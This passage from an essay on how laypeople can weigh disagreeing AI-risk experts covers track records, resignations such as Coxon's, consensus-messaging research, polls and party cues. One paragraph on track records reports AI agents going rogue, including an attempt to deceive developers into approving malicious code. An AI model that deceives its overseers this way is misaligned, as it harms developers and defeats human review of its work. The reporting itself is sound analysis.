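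Both problems affect the AI dispute. Public fear helps safety researchers attract funding, while engineers can build more freely if people are calm. A company's warning may also serve as advertising. Researchers promoting a rival technology benefit if people think today's systems are a dead end.

A voter can do better by judging each statement separately than by adding up the speaker's interests. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. An employee would probably say his company is trying its best whether or not it is. He has much less reason to volunteer that it has no plan yet, so the second half of the statement is stronger evidence.

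### Track records

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. If a person's predictions keep coming true, a novice can conclude that he knows something, even if she doesn't understand how. She can then extend some trust to the people he has trained or recommends.

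Guerrero agrees that track records are valuable when they exist, as when ten friends have all used the same mechanic for years and none has had to go back with the same fault. But often nobody has kept a record, particularly in a young field. He also wants evidence about honesty, such as whether the expert has faked data, misrepresented opponents or sold his opinion, because an expert can know the truth and not tell it.

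Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, and an expert who predicts human extinction could not collect on a bet that it will happen. But many forecasts of AI progress can be checked within months. Before believing an expert's forecast for the next five years, a voter should compare the expert's forecasts for the past five years with what happened.

A layperson needs more than a few answers to judge an expert's track record. Suppose good forecasters get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right and mediocre ones get 60 percent. If an expert has answered 8 out of 10 correctly, the likelihood ratio favouring a good forecaster over a mediocre one is only about 2.5. If he has answered 40 out of 50 correctly, it is about 97. Luck also matters when many people make predictions. Among 1,000 people who answer ten questions by tossing a coin, on average about one gets all ten right,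 and that person may well attract media attention. Precise predictions are harder to get right by luck, as in Goldman's example of landing a spacecraft on the moon, which could have been attempted in countless wrong ways.

Forecasters' track records on AI progress help with part of the question about catastrophe. Todd's comparison found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, and most of the sceptics in the 2023 trial were superforecasters. That is a reason to give less weight to the sceptics' view of how fast AI will advance, but a much weaker reason to doubt their view of what would happen next. If a voter accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, even track records that convince her progress will be rapid raise her estimate of the risk only to 10 percent. To go higher or lower, she has to decide which side is right about the danger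 itself.

Predictions about how AI systems misbehave bear more directly on the danger. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) mentions several recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue, including an attempt to deceive real software developers into approving malicious code. A researcher who predicted years ago that capable agents would deceive people deserves some credit, and one who called the idea science fiction should lose some. The credit is modest because an agent that tricks a developer is still far less capable than one that could defeat every attempt to stop it.

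### What a resignation shows

Anyone who enjoys attention can easily issue a warning, so listeners look for warnings from people who gave something up to make them. Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". The thread had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

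Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry. Hinton was at an age when many people retire, so he probably gave up less of his future career by leaving. But he was warning about a technology that had made him famous, and he said that part of him regretted his life's work.

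Sacrifices like these are, as noted earlier, better evidence that a speaker is sincere than that he is right. An example shows how much weaker the second kind of evidence is. Suppose that 30 percent of researchers would be sincerely alarmed if the danger were real, and 15 percent would be even if it weren't. Suppose also that 5 percent of alarmed researchers would give up their shares in order to warn the public, and that 0.1 percent of the others would do so for the publicity. The chance that a given researcher resigns in this way is then:

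if the danger is real: 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 1.57%

if it isn't: 0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 0.1% ≈ 0.84%

The resignation has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. A warning that requires no sacrifice is weaker evidence. If half of the alarmed researchers and a quarter of the others would give one, its ratio is only about 1.1. A listener who started at 10 percent should go up to about 17 percent after the resignation, but only to about 11 percent after the warning. However much the researcher gave up, the ratio could never exceed 2, because that is the ratio she would get if she knew for certain that he was alarmed.

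Coxon also reported things he had seen, and there he is more like Goldman's eyewitness. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was in a position to know what his colleagues thought, although he had moved to Anthropic only in July, after three years at OpenAI. Hubinger publicly confirmed this part of the account and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, though he also said, according to TechSpot, that the risk from current models was low. A voter can therefore be fairly sure that some people building AI are frightened of it. They know more than she does about how it works, but none of them has seen a superintelligent system.

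Resignations, like the public changes of mind described earlier, come almost entirely from alarmed researchers. Given the figures above, a voter should expect about 8 resignations from 1,000 researchers even if the danger isn't real, and about 16 if it is. She can therefore learn much more from how many researchers resign than from the fact that somebody did.

### When company leaders ask to slow down

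Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Coxon by saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and also published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes from this that the two men never disagreed about the facts. That may be true, but many researchers outside the companies do dispute the facts, and agreement between two people who worked at the same company can't resolve that dispute.

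A week after the resignation, CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described similar appeals from leaders across the industry. These are weaker signals than a resignation, because a company that calls for a joint slowdown gives up nothing unless the others agree, and if they do, the leading companies may keep their lead. One expert told CNA that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, and a leader risks less by calling for an agreement that is unlikely to happen.

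The fact that these leaders keep building AI doesn't prove they are lying, either. Coxon himself wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. An executive who was terrified of AI but more afraid of his rivals would call for a joint slowdown and keep building in the meantime. An executive who only wanted publicity would do the same, so a voter can't tell from their behaviour which one she is listening to.

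A layperson would learn more from a commitment that an insincere leader would avoid. Guerrero recalls a story about Chinese airline officials responsible for preventing computer failures when the year 2000 began. They were on a plane at midnight, which gave them a strong reason to do the job properly. The head of an AI company faces the same threat of extinction as everyone else, so that threat doesn't single him out as the flight did the officials. But he could back a law that would bind his own company before its rivals, or give outside inspectors the power to stop a release. Either would be good evidence that he believes his own forecast but, like a resignation, much weaker evidence that the forecast is correct.

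### Do people use these tests?

People look at credentials, but they are quicker to accept them from someone they agree with. Anderson describes an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive academic records of supposed climate authors. When an author said that global warming was a serious risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When an author with the same credentials said the risk was low, the figures were 51 percent for the first group and 86 percent for the second.

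van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, avoided such loyalties by using uncontroversial science, such as how high a bird called the northern black swift flies on moonlit nights. In three experiments, each participant read 16 short news articles. In every article, a scientist made a claim and another professor called it debatable. The researchers varied whether this critic worked in the relevant field and whether he had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that the finding could hurt. Participants then rated their belief in the claim from 0 to 10.

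| Participants | Belief when the critic worked in another field | Belief when the critic worked in the relevant field | Effect of the critic's vested interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 Australian students | 6.19 | 5.54 | Belief rose from 5.67 to 6.06 |
| 110 people of 22 nationalities | 6.24 | 5.94 | No significant effect |
| 105 Australians recruited online | 6.83 | 6.37 | No significant effect |

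All three groups rated the claim lower when the critic had the right expertise, as they should, though the difference was well under one point. Only participants who did better on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning took the critic's expertise into account when rating how much they trusted the scientist who made the claim. Only the students responded to a vested interest.

The third experiment suggests that people don't always use what they notice about a critic. Participants trusted a critic less when he had a vested interest (3.96, compared with 4.95), yet his objection seems to have reduced their belief in the claim about as much as an impartial critic's did. Some participants had missed the information about conflicts of interest. When asked whether each critic had one, participants were right about 12 times out of 16 on average, and guessing would have given 8. They judged expertise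 correctly about 14 times out of 16. Because every article included a critic, the experiments can't show how much an objection reduces belief compared with no objection.

If people treat the AI debate the same way, they will rely mostly on credentials, which will help them least because the opposing experts they see will often both be qualified. Information about what each expert stands to gain might sometimes help people choose between them, but it will have little effect.

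How people respond may also depend on why they think experts disagree. In surveys that van Antwerpen and colleagues summarise, people with less education were more likely to blame incompetence. More educated people were more likely to say that the subject was complex or partly random, or that the experts were biased. People who thought they knew the subject well tended to blame bias alone.

In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues asked 3,367 people similar questions, including climate scientists, physicists who study cosmic rays, and university students and alumni. Climate experts saw less disagreement in climate science than the students and alumni did, and thought personal and institutional biases influenced it less. The physicists, who have less data, were more willing than climate scientists to admit that experts in their field disagreed and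 that the same data could support more than one valid interpretation. AI risk has little data, like cosmic ray physics, and is surrounded by money and politics, like climate science. A newspaper reader who notices only the money may suspect that one of two opposing experts is lying when both are honest.

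## How people respond when told that experts disagree

Telling people that scientists agree slightly strengthens their belief in what the scientists say, and telling them that scientists disagree usually weakens it slightly. Most of this evidence comes from studies of climate change, vaccines, food and health. Researchers have run far fewer experiments on AI, and apparently none that randomly assigned people to see two named AI experts contradict each other.

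### Messages about agreement

A meta-analysis pooled the results of 43 experiments that compared people who were told about a scientific consensus with people who were not. Most of the experiments were about climate change, eight were about genetically modified food, and two were about vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12.

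A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. If people rate their belief from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is 3 points and an effect of 0.55 is about 14. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who has read the message gives a higher estimate of scientific agreement than about 71 percent of those who haven't, but believes the claim itself more firmly than only about 55 percent of them. If the message had no effect, both figures would be 50 percent.

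People mostly accept what they hear about scientists' views without changing their own minds very much. The true effect on belief may be even smaller. In the seven experiments that measured belief and were registered in advance, it averaged 0.08, and the data couldn't rule out zero. Still, a shift of 2 or 3 points is worthwhile for one sentence that a newspaper can print at no extra cost.

These messages worked by correcting people's underestimates of scientific agreement. In the average experiment, people who hadn't yet read a message thought that about 69 percent of scientists agreed. Someone who believes this about human-caused warming can learn that the real figure is about 97 percent. Nobody can offer a similar correction about catastrophic AI risk, because experts are divided on it.

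### Messages about disagreement

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans and varied how much disagreement among scientists they described. Hearing about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that the public assumes a very high degree of consensus by default.

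That explanation doesn't fit well with the 69 percent in the meta-analysis, since people who think nearly a third of scientists dissent aren't assuming near-unanimity. Perhaps a message that 80 percent of scientists agree makes readers start thinking about the other 20 percent. The meta-analysis counted only percentages of 82 or higher as a consensus, so overwhelming agreement may persuade people while moderate agreement raises doubts.

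*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. The kinds of uncertainty it compares include consensus uncertainty, where a message reports that experts or their evidence conflict, and technical uncertainty, where a message gives an error range or a probability. Of the 29 publications that tested consensus uncertainty, 17 found a negative effect, and none found that it increased people's belief in the message, trust in its source or willingness to follow its advice. Technical uncertainty had either positive effects or no effect.

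Some of those negative effects aren't a problem. In five of the 17 publications, the only drop Gustafson and Rice list is in how certain people thought the experts were. Someone who reads that experts disagree and concludes that they are less certain has understood the article. One result went in the opposite direction. In an experiment on electromagnetic fields, people who read about conflicting views rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly.

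Gustafson and Rice suggest several reasons for the pattern. People may dislike conflict more than vagueness. They may also form a rough average of what experts think, so a dissenter lowers the average support for the claim. And reported disagreement is the only kind of uncertainty that gives people direct evidence against the claim, because it means that somebody qualified rejects the claim. If either of the last two reasons is right, people are responding sensibly.

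A negative effect in this research means that people moved away from whatever the message claimed. A message about AI can claim either danger or safety. If the pattern holds, quoting a doubtful colleague in an article about a scientist who fears human extinction would make readers less worried, while quoting a critic in an article about a company that considers its new model safe would make them more worried. The effect of disagreement on public concern may therefore depend on which side journalists treat as the news. The few results on perceived risk are mixed. One experiment in the review, on genetically modified food, found that disagreement raised people's sense of risk when it involved government agencies, while another, on various scientific topics, found that disagreement lowered it.

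*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and gives the most recent estimate of the average effect. Reported disagreement lowered people's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations and had no effect on how credible they found the message. The effect on attitudes is the same size as the effect of a consensus message on belief, but in the opposite direction. Unlike Gustafson and Rice, Guo and colleagues found that technical uncertainty also lowered attitudes slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at "10 to 20 percent" may therefore lose about as much persuasive power by giving a range as by mentioning that a colleague disagrees, though he doesn't seem to lose credibility either way.

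### The same news, opposite reactions

An average effect close to zero can hide large changes in opposite directions. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Nan and Daily in which people read that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety. Supporters of vaccines became more supportive and opponents became more opposed, apparently because each group found something in the dispute that confirmed its view.

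How people respond can also depend on whether they trust scientists. Gustafson and Rice report that Aklin and Urpelainen ran two experiments, on 3,331 people, that presented different levels of expert agreement, such as 60, 80 and 98 percent. More agreement increased support for environmental policy only among people who already trusted scientists. It reduced support among those who didn't, possibly because they saw near-unanimity as collusion. People who distrust scientists might find a visible argument between AI researchers more convincing than a joint statement.

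*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on COVID-19 vaccines (600 people) and extreme weather (1,001 people). Admitting uncertainty made people trust the evidence and its source more when the evidence contradicted their existing beliefs, and less when it supported them. If this extends to disagreement between experts, a campaigner who writes "many experts think I'm wrong" would gain trust among sceptics and lose some among supporters. But the effects on trust seemed to be independent of the effects on what people went on to believe.

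The effect of disagreement also depends on the topic. In an earlier experiment of their own, Gustafson and Rice found that disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Results from one topic may therefore not hold for another, and AI differs from all three in that most people have had only a few years to form an opinion about it.

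### What people infer about the scientists

When people hear how much scientists agree, they also learn something about the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. Participants rated their own belief from 0 to 100 at each of the five levels. Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for every extra percentage point of consensus, so an increase from 50 to 99 percent agreement raised belief by about 12 points (49 × 0.24).

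That is a small change for such a large difference in evidence. Participants may reasonably have assumed that climate scientists' mistakes aren't independent, so even near-unanimity isn't proof. Or they may have made up their minds about climate change long before.

Orchinik and colleagues also asked about scientists' skill (the chance that an unbiased scientist would detect the truth) and bias (the chance that a scientist would take a position regardless of the evidence). Each extra point of consensus raised the perceived skill of the scientists who accepted human-caused warming by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Both inferences make sense, since a field might be nearly unanimous because its members are good at finding the truth or because they all lean the same way.

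Belief rose partly because people came to think better of the scientists. This accounted for about 45 percent of the total effect on belief in the main experiment, 40 percent in one follow-up and only 9 percent in another, so the exact share is uncertain. About a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change as the consensus grew, and 54 percent lowered their rating when the consensus went from 97 to 99 percent. Some of those drops are probably noise, because few people can rate the same belief consistently five times on a 100-point scale. But people who inferred that the scientists were skilled were more likely to move towards the scientists' view.

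Read in reverse, the results suggest that people might see an evenly split field as about 7 points less skilled and about 5 points less biased than one in which 99 percent of experts agree. People who hear AI researchers contradict each other might then doubt that the researchers know the answer, but also be less likely to suspect them of colluding.

People who doubt climate scientists' skill usually doubt the danger too, but doubting AI researchers' skill could make people more worried, because those researchers belong to the field that is building the technology. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, makes this argument. It compares AI research to early alchemy and treats the split between the three Turing Award winners as abnormal for a mature technical field. By contrast, it estimates that roughly 100 of 100 Manhattan Project scientists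 would have said that nuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. The comparison is a little unfair, since those scientists were judging a weapon built to destroy cities, while AI researchers are arguing about systems that don't exist yet. But a reader who accepts it will become more worried on hearing that experts disagree.

Someone would have to test which reaction is more common. Orchinik and colleagues studied only Americans and only climate change. Their participants thought, on average, that 78 percent of climate scientists agreed, so the fictional even split contradicted what most of them believed. People could take a report of an even split on AI risk seriously.

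Reading a paragraph about the long history of climate science raised belief by 2.4 points at every level of consensus, about as much as a ten-point increase in expert agreement did. People who study the risks of advanced AI can't easily use this method, because their field is young and has few successes to describe.

### When people read arguments about AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, including 500 in the largest. People first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous and gave their estimate again. One argument was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

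In the first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 80 polls. When AI Impacts left out the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the largest poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

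This is weak evidence that hearing both sides calms people down. The first poll had only 40 participants, and AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly choosing who saw the counterarguments. It is also unclear how carefully participants read the arguments. They rated the dummy argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven, and one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

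The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least, behind even the one about music. AI Impacts found this interesting because people so often use the argument in public. A reader who commented on the results noticed that the argument included a number. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but participants across the polls had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11. Most of them already thought the danger was greater than the experts in the example did, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the public won't follow experts.

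Suppose people move a quarter of the way towards an expert's figure. Someone who starts at 24 percent and hears an expert say 5 percent drops to about 19, and someone who starts at 1 percent rises to 2. Because most people start above 5 percent, the average falls. On this explanation, the argument failed to raise estimates because people followed the experts rather than ignoring them.

The two explanations make different predictions. If people were following the experts, those who started below 5 percent should have raised their estimates. AI Impacts has published the individual answers, so anyone can check this, but a clear result is unlikely. The largest poll spread 500 people over eleven arguments, so only about 45 read this one, and about 16 of them changed their estimates if they did so as often as everyone else. A better test would give one group a figure of 5 percent and another 30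 percent, and see whether their estimates moved in opposite directions.

The starting estimates may not reflect real beliefs. The same reader doubted that the typical person expects a one in nine chance of extinction, because the world would look quite different if they did. People also gave substantially lower answers when they chose from ranges that included "less than 1 percent" than when they typed a number or moved a slider. If a question's format can change answers that much, a shift of one or two points after reading an argument means little.

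Counterarguments didn't lower worry at a public event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections from Kestin, the moderator, for about 35. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered theirs.

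The audience was unusual, since people who gave the danger about even odds had chosen to spend an evening hearing about it. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker helped to run it. But Soares could reply to each objection at the event, whereas the printed counterarguments in the first AI Impacts poll went unanswered, and this difference may explain the opposite result. The reader who commented on the polls suggested printing a reply after each counterargument, to see whether the direction of the effect changed again.

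Newcomers reacted most strongly. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour with one advocate. Some of that increase may reflect real learning. But an informed person would know that specialists are deeply divided, so newcomers who became more certain may have moved further from an informed view in that respect.

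### When the message comes from one side

Experiments show that one-sided messages can shift people's opinions about AI, at least slightly. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on AI that benefits society, in which messages about scientific consensus made people think that scientists agreed more. People who perceived more agreement tended to have more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research. These associations are weaker evidence than a direct comparison between people who did and didn't see the messages, because people who perceive more agreement may be more hopeful for other reasons.

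This may give optimists an advantage. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey suggests that researchers largely agree that AI can do a lot of good, but they disagree about catastrophe. If everyone reports expert opinion accurately, the public will hear that scientists agree about the benefits and disagree about the worst danger. Experiments on other subjects suggest that expert agreement persuades people and disagreement dissuades them. If the same is true of AI, accurate reporting would make the public more optimistic, though probably only slightly, because these effects are small.

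The largest experiments on AI risk tested warnings in the news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI threatening humanity. A second group read five about present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing wouldn't differ between groups.

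Reading five headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. That increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

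Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, as many critics claim, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In their second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts these results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open whether such talk affects what institutions fund and regulate.

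Each group in these experiments read only one kind of headline, so no participant had to reconcile conflicting claims. Someone who follows the news for a month will see a Nobel laureate predict disaster and a company scientist dismiss it. Seeing both could have a smaller effect than seeing either alone, or the more frightening claim might have a lasting effect.

### The closest things to a test

In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT debated Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell before a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33 percent opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell had gained 4 percent of the vote by the end, according to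 the blog Global Nerdy.

An evening with four leading experts therefore changed the overall result very little. That fits with the 2023 trial, in which eight weeks of argument barely moved either side. But a four-point change could mean that a few people switched to the sceptics, or that many switched each way and almost cancelled out. The audience had also chosen to attend, and we can't tell from the vote whether people were responding to the arguments or to the speakers' manner.

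Opinion polls give a better comparison, though they mention "technology leaders" rather than experts. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months in some AI development, and 69 percent supported a pause. In a second poll, YouGov asked three groups different versions of the question. According to a summary by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, support was 58 percent when the question mentioned nobody's opinion, 61 percent when it mentioned the leaders who wanted a pause, and 60 percent when it also included a short statement of opposition.

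The opposing statement lowered support by about one point, which could easily be chance. But the endorsement had added only about three points, so there was little to undo. People may not have known or cared who the technology leaders were, or a pause may have sounded sensible enough without them. An endorsement by someone famous might have a larger effect, and so might a rebuttal by someone equally famous.

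Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans later that month. It told people that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others didn't, and 51 percent supported one. This is lower than any of YouGov's figures, but the wording isn't necessarily the reason. Rethink Priorities recruited its participants differently, and it estimated that a fifth of the public took a neutral position. YouGov's two polls differed by eight points when both mentioned only the leaders in favour, which is more than the difference between any two versions in its second poll. So comparing separate polls can't show how mentioning the opposing view affected support. The same problem applies to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a 2025 poll that mentioned only experts who had proposed a pause and found 67 percent in favour.

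### What a proper experiment would need

The simplest useful design would assign people at random to read one of five short articles, identical except for the experts in them.

| Article | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| No expert opinion | Where people stand without a cue |
| One expert warns of catastrophe | The effect of a warning alone |
| One expert says the danger is remote | The effect of a reassurance alone |
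| Both experts, with equal space | The effect of visible disagreement |
| Both experts, plus survey results for the whole field | Whether knowing how opinion divides changes the effect |

If the warning and the reassurance are equally persuasive, people who read both should end up close to those who read neither. If fear is more memorable than calm, they should end up more worried. The final article matters because giving two experts equal space makes the profession look evenly split, whatever the real numbers are. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, for example, reported that three of five experts said no. The count is accurate for those five people, but readers could easily take it as a finding about the field.

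The researchers would have to vary which expert gives which message. If Geoffrey Hinton always gives the warning and Yann LeCun always gives the reassurance, the researchers cannot tell whether readers are responding to the message or to the person giving it. They could solve this by inventing experts with equal credentials and having each one give the warning in half of the articles and the reassurance in the other half. A separate version with the real people would show how much their reputations add to the effect.

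The study would also need roughly 1,100 people per group, or 5,500 for all five articles, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which is about what Guo and colleagues found for reported disagreement. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had about 1,200 per group, so this is feasible. Asking participants for their views a week or two beforehand would reveal whether a small average change hides large changes in opposite directions, as it did in the vaccine experiment. Asking how skilled and how biased they think AI researchers are would show whether disagreement makes people dismiss the danger or distrust the people building the technology.

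To find out whether the articles helped anyone, the study would also need a well-informed group for comparison. This group could spend several days reading the best arguments on both sides and questioning the experts. Researchers could then ask everyone to vote on the same few AI policies, and see whether people who had read two short opposing statements voted more like this group than people who had read nothing did.

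## When party cues help and when they mislead

When experts disagree about AI, voters who can't decide which scientist to believe can adopt their party's position. This makes sense if the party's leaders want roughly what the voters want and understand the question better than they do. It works badly if the leaders know no more than the voters, or if the voters follow them only out of party loyalty.

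### How a party cue works

A party cue changes opinion only if a leader takes a position, the party's supporters learn what it is, and some of them adopt it. If a cue raises support by 10 percentage points among supporters who hear it, but only 30 percent hear it, support across the party rises by 3 points. Because researchers tell every participant where the party stands, experiments measure a cue's potential effect rather than its usual effect.

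Supporters may adopt their party's position because they share its values. A voter who agrees with her party on most things can treat its recommendation as advice from people who want what she wants and have staff to read the bill. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the party shares her interests on a tax bill and a 70 percent chance that it knows which outcome serves them. By the formula given earlier for a speaker's reliability, its recommendation is right with probability 0.63 + 0.15, or 78 percent. If the chance that it knows is only 20 percent, as it might be on AI catastrophe, the figure falls to 58 percent.

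People may also adopt their party's position out of loyalty. *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* describes the common argument that people find it distressing to disagree with a group they feel attached to, which gives them a motive to adopt its position. A loyal supporter would follow her party even if she had good reason to think it was wrong.

Voters who use a party label in place of missing information look the same from the outside as voters whose loyalty distorts their reasoning, so researchers try to tell them apart by changing what they know. The label should matter less to the first group once they can read what the policy does. The second group should dismiss even good arguments once they learn that their leader disagrees. Neither test is perfect, because a voter who has read a summary of a bill may still reasonably think that her party knows more about it.

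### When labels outweighed the policy

The best-known evidence for loyalty comes from *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003). Cohen recruited students with strong views on welfare and showed them what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, food stamps and paid college tuition. The harsh version paid $250, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Both plans were more extreme than any real American programme.

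One version of the report said that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other version reversed these figures. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Students and plan | Rating when Democrats backed it | Rating when Republicans backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
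| Liberals, harsh plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, harsh plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported even a harsh welfare plan if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even a generous one if Republicans did. In a second experiment, on 54 liberal students, those who saw no party labels preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. Among those told that Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one, the preference reversed, to 5.00 for the harsh plan and 3.20 for the generous one. Students who thought they knew a lot about welfare followed their party just as much as the others.

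In a third experiment, on conservatives, those who saw party labels remembered about as many details of the plans as those who didn't, so they hadn't simply skimmed the report. A fourth experiment suggested that the party's support changed what people assumed about a plan's effects and which moral values they thought it served. Few people noticed their party's influence. In the first experiment, students rated its effect on their opinion at 3.25 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for the details of the plan. Cohen also found that people expected others to be swayed by their party, especially their opponents.

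These were small experiments on committed partisans, with 72 students in the main analysis of the first. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, so some students may have responded to the arguments. When Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals, learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan still lowered its rating from 5.20 to 4.07. A liberal might also accept a harsh plan because she assumes the alternative is worse. But participants in the third experiment saw both plans side by side, and conservatives still preferred the generous one when Republicans backed it.

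### When arguments still counted

Later experiments found a larger role for policy content. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock reported two experiments in which people read about changes to health care policy. Descriptions of the policy affected their attitudes at least as much as party cues did, and the cues didn't seem to stop them from thinking about the policy. Cohen's results may have differed partly because he deliberately chose people with strong partisan views. Bullock also warned that people rarely see even a modest description of a policy.

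NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* summarises more recent work by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague that distinguishes having information from thinking hard. People given clear information about a policy relied less on party cues, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. This fits the view that people use party labels when they don't know enough about a policy. A voter who thinks hard about an AI bill without knowing what it requires will probably still follow her party's position.

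In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) described experiments on oil drilling and immigration that varied the strength of the arguments and how divided the parties appeared. When the parties seemed fairly close, people tended to favour the side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in their opinions. Deep party divisions may therefore lead voters to use less information but feel better informed.

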